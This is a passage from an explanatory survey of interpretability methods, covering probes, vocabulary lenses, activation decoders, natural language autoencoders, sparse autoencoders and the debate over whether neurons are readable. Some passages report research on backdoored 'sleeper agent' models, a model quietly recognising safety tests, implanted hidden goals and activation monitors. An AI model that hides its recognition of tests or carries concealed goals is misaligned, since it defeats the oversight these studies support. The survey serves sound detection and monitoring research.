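Some uses of probes don't need this causal evidence. A detector for bad behaviour, for example, is useful whether or not the model relies on the direction it measures. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built one for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. They took the average activation when the answer to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" was "yes", subtracted the average for "no", and used the resulting direction as the detector. A randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a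 randomly chosen ordinary one over 99% of the time, although the data used to build the detector included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. However, the triggered activations lay so far from the ordinary ones that many directions would have separated them. A model that became deceptive without this deliberate training might be harder to detect.

### Projecting activations onto the vocabulary

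Probes require labelled data, while the logit lens needs only the model. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, using GPT-2. A model normally multiplies only its final vector by the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector at an earlier layer l:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l)) · W_U

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Rai and colleagues connect the method to the idea that each layer refines a prediction of the next token. On the sequence A B C A B from the induction example, C might enter the top 20 tokens at layer 6 of a 12-layer model and rank first by the last layer. Researchers can also apply the lens to the output of a single attention or feed-forward block before it joins the residual stream, which shows which tokens that block promotes.

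The formula assumes that intermediate vectors have the same format as the final one. That assumption works tolerably well for GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens often gave implausible tokens for other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The problem is worst in early layers, which are furthest from the output. Their tuned lens first translates each layer's vector with a learned matrix A(l) and offset b(l):

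TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise KL(p_final ‖ p(l)), averaged over ordinary text. This Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the distribution read from layer l differs from the model's output distribution. Training needs no labelled data because the target is the model's own final prediction.

The same target can also make the tuned lens hide intermediate steps, because training rewards the translation for anticipating the final answer. If a prompt asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, a researcher would like to see "Italy" in the middle layers, but the tuned lens may already show "euro".

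In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, partly to make such steps visible. They measured how a small change to the vector at one layer alters the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones, and averaged this effect over many prompts. The resulting matrix, J(l), replaces the translation that the tuned lens learns. The J-lens therefore shows which words a vector makes more likely at any later point in the text, while the tuned lens is fitted only to the next word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeated the output.

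Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the J-lens's noise to positions that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In preliminary results, the J++ lens identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. All of these lenses produce single tokens. If the tokenizer splits "photoperiodism" into several pieces, a lens may show only "photo", which could also come from "photograph".

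### Using a language model as the decoder

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, gets past the single-token limit by having a language model put the activation into words. One of their examples concerns the word "CEO" in "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars". To see what the model encodes there, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save the vector at "CEO" from some layer.
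2. Write a second prompt that encourages repetition, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, replacing the vector at "?" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue, and read the output.

If the output is "Jeff Bezos", the vector at "CEO" probably identifies a particular person. If it is just "CEO", the layer may encode little more than the word itself. A different second prompt could draw out a longer description or another kind of fact. The method needs no training, but the model has therefore not been trained to process transplanted vectors. The transplant can push it into an abnormal state that distorts or loses some of the information.

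In *LatentQA* (2026), Pan and colleagues trained a decoder to answer questions about a model's activations. They gave a target model an instruction, such as replying with a touch of triumphant hubris, and saved its activations. Another language model wrote questions about how the target model would behave, with answers based on the instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder to answer those questions from the activations. Later "activation oracles" are trained the same way on more varied tasks.

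A decoder can answer correctly without revealing anything about the target model's processing, because it is a language model with its own knowledge and may work out what the input text was and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions on topics such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA decoder averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama 3.1 8B also got 64% when it read the text with no access to activations. With Ministral 8B, reading the text scored higher than both methods.

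Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a target model on facts about invented people, so that it contained information its decoder lacked. When both the names and the facts were made up, LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every type of question. They also did the reverse, training the decoder but not the target on the facts. A decoder that faithfully reported the target's knowledge should have failed, but LatentQA got 45% of favourite foods right. Guessing could explain some of these answers, though probably not all, since the decoder had learned at most ten possible values for each attribute. The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks. Still, they show that a decoder, like a probe, needs to be compared with a model that is given only the text.

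### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

A question-answering decoder also has to learn from cases where researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

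‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be attending to at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries, the NLA explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to 60–80%.

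To check the descriptions, the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French. This barely affected reconstruction, which makes a hidden code unlikely. They also tested whether editing a description could steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet by rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The steering worked only about half the time, with the model ending the line in "mouse" or "house".

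The most convincing check came from a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested, well before the switch, that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

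Some claims lack such independent evidence. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised safety and capability tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate fell when they made the prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards believing it was being tested. These results support using the rate to compare evaluations, but they don't show how often the model believed it was being tested.

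In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly answer the objection that decoders only repeat the input. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, it was more accurate when reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text itself. The activations seem to contain knowledge that the model cannot readily state. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either input, so using a stronger model is the easiest option for these tasks.

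### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the input text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split descriptions from the four publicly released NLAs into individual claims and had a language model compare each one with the source. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The descriptions were still informative, since a reader who had only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

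In one example, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but the description correctly indicates that the passage is about somebody's real name, and the names share some letters with the correct one. These near misses can help the reconstructor, so training may reward them.

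Lek and colleagues measured whether the source text supports an NLA's claims, so a correct statement about what the model expects next could count as unsupported. Their figures therefore don't show that 76–93% of an NLA's claims about a model's internal state are false. Nobody knows that rate, because there is usually nothing to check the claims against.

It is also unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. In the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. They also proved that the objective can fail to reward a true and informative statement. For activations of length one, the lowest achievable error is

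2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all activations compatible with the description z. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The statement "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The error stays at 2 and the statement earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, so that ruling out north and south helps it remove the noise. This preserved much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

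Bazzani and Mossing took a more direct approach and rewarded the verbaliser for claims that a language model could verify against the text. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague and full of hedges. Bazzani and Mossing also found that long training on reconstruction can displace useful content, as the descriptions got worse at indicating a book's historical period even while reconstruction kept improving.

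Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than its claims about names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Activation oracles have similar faults, and their answers can be harder to assess critically because the question itself suggests one. Simple rewording of the question changed their scores by up to 10%.

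Such tools are increasingly needed because recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave this as one reason Anthropic wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The December post describes improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors as increasingly urgent.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the researcher already knows what to look for.

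| Method | Needs | Can miss | A good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | Properties nobody thought to test; nonlinear encodings | The property is decodable at this layer |
| Probe with intervention | Labelled examples and a behaviour to measure | Backup copies and other routes | This direction affects this behaviour |
| Logit lens | Only the model | Information in a different format from the output | The vector already favours certain tokens |
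| Tuned lens | Training for each layer on unlabelled text | Intermediate steps | The final prediction is recoverable at this layer |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients over many prompts | Concepts longer than a token; very early and late layers | The vector tends to promote certain words |
| Patchscopes | A suitable second prompt | Information that the transplant distorts | A hypothesis about the vector's content |
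| Question-answering decoder | Fine-tuning on questions with known answers | Facts that the decoder itself doesn't know | A hypothesis, if reading the text alone does worse |
| NLA | Training two language models | Exact details; information that doesn't help reconstruction | A theme to investigate |

A probe is the better choice for a known property, and it takes little enough compute to run continuously. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so using one to cover a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. An NLA can also miss information the researcher needs because of the layer it reads. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model with an implanted hidden goal, an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the goal, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only some of the resulting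 habits.

When researchers don't know what to look for, an NLA can suggest an explanation for another method to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for a sum, but Opus 4.6 answered 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The researchers then traced the influence of individual SAE features on the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the question, and it had more influence on the answer than the feature for the tool's result.

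## Listing everything a model represents: neurons or learned features

The feature for numbers ending in 91, which helped to explain why Opus 4.6 answered 491, came from a long list that an SAE had already learned. Researchers make such lists in open-ended feature studies, without deciding beforehand what the list should contain. They still have to choose what kind of unit to list, and the model's own neurons are the obvious candidates. Around 2023, many researchers decided that neurons were too muddled and turned to SAE features instead. In late 2026, several groups argued that this switch had been a mistake, or at least premature.

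### Observing, explaining and scoring

The procedure is much the same whether the units are neurons or learned features. The researcher looks at the passages on which a unit fires most strongly, explains what they have in common, and scores the explanation by how well it predicts the unit's behavior on new passages.

Scoring matters because the top passages usually fit several explanations. Suppose a neuron fires on "whisk the eggs", "simmer for ten minutes" and "chop the onions". It might respond to cooking, to instructions or to verbs at the start of a sentence. Testing it on a restaurant review and a washing-machine manual would help separate these explanations, but testing it only on more recipes would not.

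In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole procedure for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron from samples of its activations, then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7%.

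Detection and generation tests are easier. In a detection test, a judge reads the explanation and picks out the passages on which the unit fires, without guessing how strongly. In a generation test, a language model writes new text to fit the explanation, and the researcher checks whether the unit responds. Automated labels can be as good as human ones by these standards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had language models describe all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On its own metrics, these descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human descriptions of a sample.

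Researchers make subjective choices before they score an explanation. They choose the text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. They decide whether to look at weak activations, where a unit's behaviour tends to be more varied. They also decide whether "vehicles" counts as a single concept, and so whether a neuron that fires on cars and lorries has one meaning or two. Using a language model makes these choices more consistent, but a person still writes its instructions. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) treats extracting features and checking that they match human concepts as separate steps, and bases the check on behavioural tasks. A method could therefore do well at extraction and still produce features that nobody can name.

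### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition could explain the neurons' poor scores, since no short label fits a polysemantic neuron, one that takes part in several features. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cautions that superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity researchers observe in neurons. A network with two features and two neurons can have polysemantic neurons without superposition if each feature's direction lies between the two neurons' axes.

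The smallest useful example of superposition has three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The model stores a set of active features by adding their directions. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others.

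| Active features | Stored vector | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly because the ReLU removes the interference. It recovers two active features at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is usually inactive.

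To see how sparse they need to be, suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. A model without superposition could give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always output zero for feature 3. Its squared error would be 1 whenever feature 3 was active, or p on average. The 120-degree arrangement makes an error of 1/2 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages out at

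1.5p² + 1.5p³

When p is 1%, this is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for the model that drops a feature. When p is 50%, it is 0.56 compared with 0.5, so dropping the feature is better. In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained small networks on artificial data and found the same pattern. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, often arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

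This shows that superposition can be useful and that training can produce it, but not how much superposition a large language model contains or where it occurs.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a list

If a model does use superposition, a researcher who can see only the stored vectors has to work backwards to find the features. SAEs are designed for this. An SAE takes an activation vector h, encodes it as a much longer list of feature strengths f, and decodes that list into an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

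f = ReLU(W_enc · (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of f is the strength of that feature in this particular activation. Training on a large number of activations minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises the total strength of the features, so the SAE uses only a few at a time. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers also fix the length of each column of W_dec, since training could otherwise make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the columns.

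The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also makes every active feature look weaker than it is, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature of strength a is present and the SAE has found its direction. The best value of f minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE's value for the feature is 0.9.

Three variants from 2024 deal with this in different ways. In gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, one part of the encoder decides whether a feature is active and another estimates its strength, and the penalty applies only to the decision. Gated SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs with half as many active features. The same group's JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a learned threshold. Values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero.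 The penalty applies to the number of active features, whatever their strength.

TopK SAEs, from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero instead of using an L1 penalty. This lets the researcher choose the sparsity directly rather than search for a suitable λ. But a full stop gets as many features as a word with a complicated meaning. A later variant, BatchTopK, sets only the average number of features per token across a batch.

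At their best, SAEs have found features that are much easier to label than neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, though the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

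### What the learned lists leave out or distort

SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the errors hurt the model's performance. One way to measure this is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse it gets at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than 10% of the compute, and sometimes less than 1%. Studying circuits of SAE features means inserting SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further. Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but replied that it is difficult to convert the loss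 in performance to compute, because this requires a reliable curve relating a model's compute to its performance.

Many features also never fire. These dead features made up about 2% of the smallest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had a million features, and about 65% of the largest. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die without preventive measures. With them, only 7% died in their SAE of 16 million features. Dead features mostly waste computing power, and researchers can at least count them. Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features among the known failures.

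Splitting is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a definitive list. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on the same small model. One feature in a small SAE fired on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three features in its place: one for digits in base64, one for letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. All four features are sensible, so the number of features in the model seems to depend on the SAE size the researcher chose.

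Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied features for a word's first letter and found one that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information. They found the same pattern across hundreds of SAEs. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because representing the word as "starts with S" plus "short" takes two active features, but one is enough if the direction for "short" already includes some of the direction for "starts with S". A monitor built on such a feature would miss some cases that fit the feature's label. Choosing JumpReLU or TopK doesn't remove the cause, as both still reward using fewer features. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the list to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest, so training penalizes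 gaps in general features.

The features an SAE learns depend even on its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed that set those weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than those with an L1 penalty. The unshared features need not be meaningless, since two SAEs could choose different samples from a very large set of real features. But it is hard to call either list *the* features of the model. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations. Features that are easy to label don't show that a list is the right one, since researchers have found such features even in transformers with random weights.

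### Weekdays on a circle

SAEs also assume that each feature is a single direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. This assumption fits a feature like "this text is in French" reasonably well, but it fits the days of the week less well, because they form a cycle and can't be ranked from weakest to strongest.

Engels and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of SAE features that belonged together and found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An idealised version puts day number k at

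(cos(360° · k/7), sin(360° · k/7))

Counting forward then becomes rotation. Moving ahead two days, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Sunday to Tuesday, means turning about 103 degrees. Months form a similar circle with twelve points.

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use the circle or whether it is only a pattern in a plot. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, and changed the starting day's position on the circle. The answers changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the models used the circle for the calculation.

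This rules out the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form is still viable, since many concepts do seem to have their own direction. Even the circle lies in a plane, so researchers can isolate it with linear algebra. But an SAE may split the circle into seven separate features, and a list with entries for "Monday" and "Tuesday" wouldn't show that the model can get from one to the other by moving around the circle.

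### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had turned to SAEs because of a misdiagnosis. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, was partly responsible for it, having co-authored *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project. The essay drew attention well beyond the field. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised it.

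Much of the argument is about two famous examples from InceptionV1. The first is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press account of the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water also excite it, while round shapes push its activation in the negative direction.

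Researchers had missed this partly because they relied on an algorithm that generated the image that excited a neuron most. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that these images tended to acquire whiskers and fur. Cammarata's newer method generates images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and it also examines what drives the neuron most strongly negative. This improves on the old evidence because the V-shape explanation predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars.

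The second example is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons. *Zoom In* presented this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata found no later neuron that reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same form. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and the network uses that information for both cars and dogs.

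Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. With the same training data and model size, but with architectural improvements of the kind that later became standard, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In a harsher test that 雷峰网 describes, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained again from scratch. The ten neurons became more general, and one covered curves that ten separate detectors had previously divided up by angle. Superposition might instead have led each neuron to take on a mix of unrelated features.

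The squeezed layer is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. Curves are very common in photographs, and in the three-feature example superposition only helps when features are rare. A language model must handle a huge number of rare things, such as the names of minor towns, so superposition can help it much more.

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In most current models, a neuron's value is the product of two readings of the residual stream, so it can be strongly positive or negative. Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% remained unexplained.

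The main explanation for the offshoots is what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it had unrelated meanings. Weak activations often seem unrelated too. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, and some of its apparently unrelated activations predicted that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

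This is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to interpret, because one can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps. Cammarata offers the figure as a rough guide and acknowledges that it depends on how far one goes into the weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The essay's argument depends less on the exact percentage than on why two things share a neuron.

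### Testing the labels

A neuron's label is more convincing if it has passed a test it could have failed. In November 2026, Goodfire published such tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token to a few of many specialised feed-forward blocks, called experts. To find out which activations matter, the researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts to zero. This increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which makes it more reasonable to concentrate on strong activations when labelling a neuron.

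Next, they traced what causes each neuron to fire and how its output affects later neurons. They grouped cases with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

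Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge who had only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where it fired from random text with 95% accuracy. To test whether a description captured enough detail, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could repair. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

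The repair test is the most informative of these because it measures whether the description preserves the information the model uses. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires in one of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995. Random text is also an easy comparison, since a description as vague as "American geography" would be enough to pick out many passages about Colorado.

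In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, and they used the J-lens to read which words that vector promotes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only the inputs that make it fire. An automated description of those inputs doesn't mention John.

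In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning across most layers, which removes another reason for avoiding neurons. The 1% figure concerns what a neuron adds on a particular occasion, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. Cammarata's 90% figure instead concerns the range of things each pole responds to.

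In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results are decent for units that need no additional training, and they would be surprising if most of the neurons' labels were wrong.

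Neurons have two advantages over SAE features that don't depend on these scores. Research groups studying the same model all work with the same neurons, while two SAEs may share only 30% of their features. Neurons are also part of the original model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. But they are found only in the feed-forward blocks, so listing them all would still leave out the attention heads and the residual stream.

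Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a typical model's residual stream (the vectors that pass between layers) but not in its neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has fewer dimensions, so it needs more compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components and found fewer active components than there were neurons. If this is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need SAEs or probes for the residual stream. The evidence is mainly theoretical arguments and toy models, so this is still a hypothesis and doesn't settle the dispute.

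### Whether labels explain what a model does

A researcher might label every neuron correctly and still be unable to explain how the model writes a working program or why it deceives someone. Several objections to Cammarata's essay concern the difficulty of explaining such behaviour. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised those that MIT Technology Review had collected. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and argued that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

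Potts's first point is somewhat weaker now that Goodfire has published its tests, which came out nearly four weeks after the essay. Cammarata co-authored the tests, so they are not independent support, but the posts by Shone and Dunlap come from a different group. The second point still stands. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure concerns how much of a model's workings researchers understand, while Cammarata's concerns how many neuron poles have a recognisable function.

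According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata conceded part of this in his reply. He said that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the result is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Combinations probably matter a great deal, judging by how many neurons models need. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied Goodfire's sparsity test to 23 open models. The test finds how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many. The increase was smaller in the other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

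| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse when more of its neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues had not applied their rule to a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model routes tokens to experts. A neuron may seem to respond only to chemistry because it never receives anything else. It isn't known whether this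 also happens in the model Goodfire tested.

Nobody can follow 286,000 labelled neurons for each token, but a single behaviour may need far fewer, because most of what a model must predict to keep its loss low has nothing to do with that behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first released by Transluce in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. When given a city and asked for the capital of its state, a model used small groups of neurons for intermediate steps such as finding the state, and steering those groups changed the answer.

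This is the best evidence that labelled neurons can explain a model's behaviour in addition to describing its parts, but the behaviours are simple and have clear right answers. Factual recall is messier. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A person can understand each neuron's contribution, but the full explanation is a long list of small influences, with no single place where the fact is stored.

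It is also uncertain whether the labels hold in unusual situations, where an explanation would be most useful. A neuron that reliably means "Colorado" in web pages might do something else in a very different prompt. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Several of the text decoders failed a similar comparison. Neuron labels have passed tests of whether they predict a neuron's activity, but there is much less evidence about whether they help predict the model's behaviour.

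## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour, step by step

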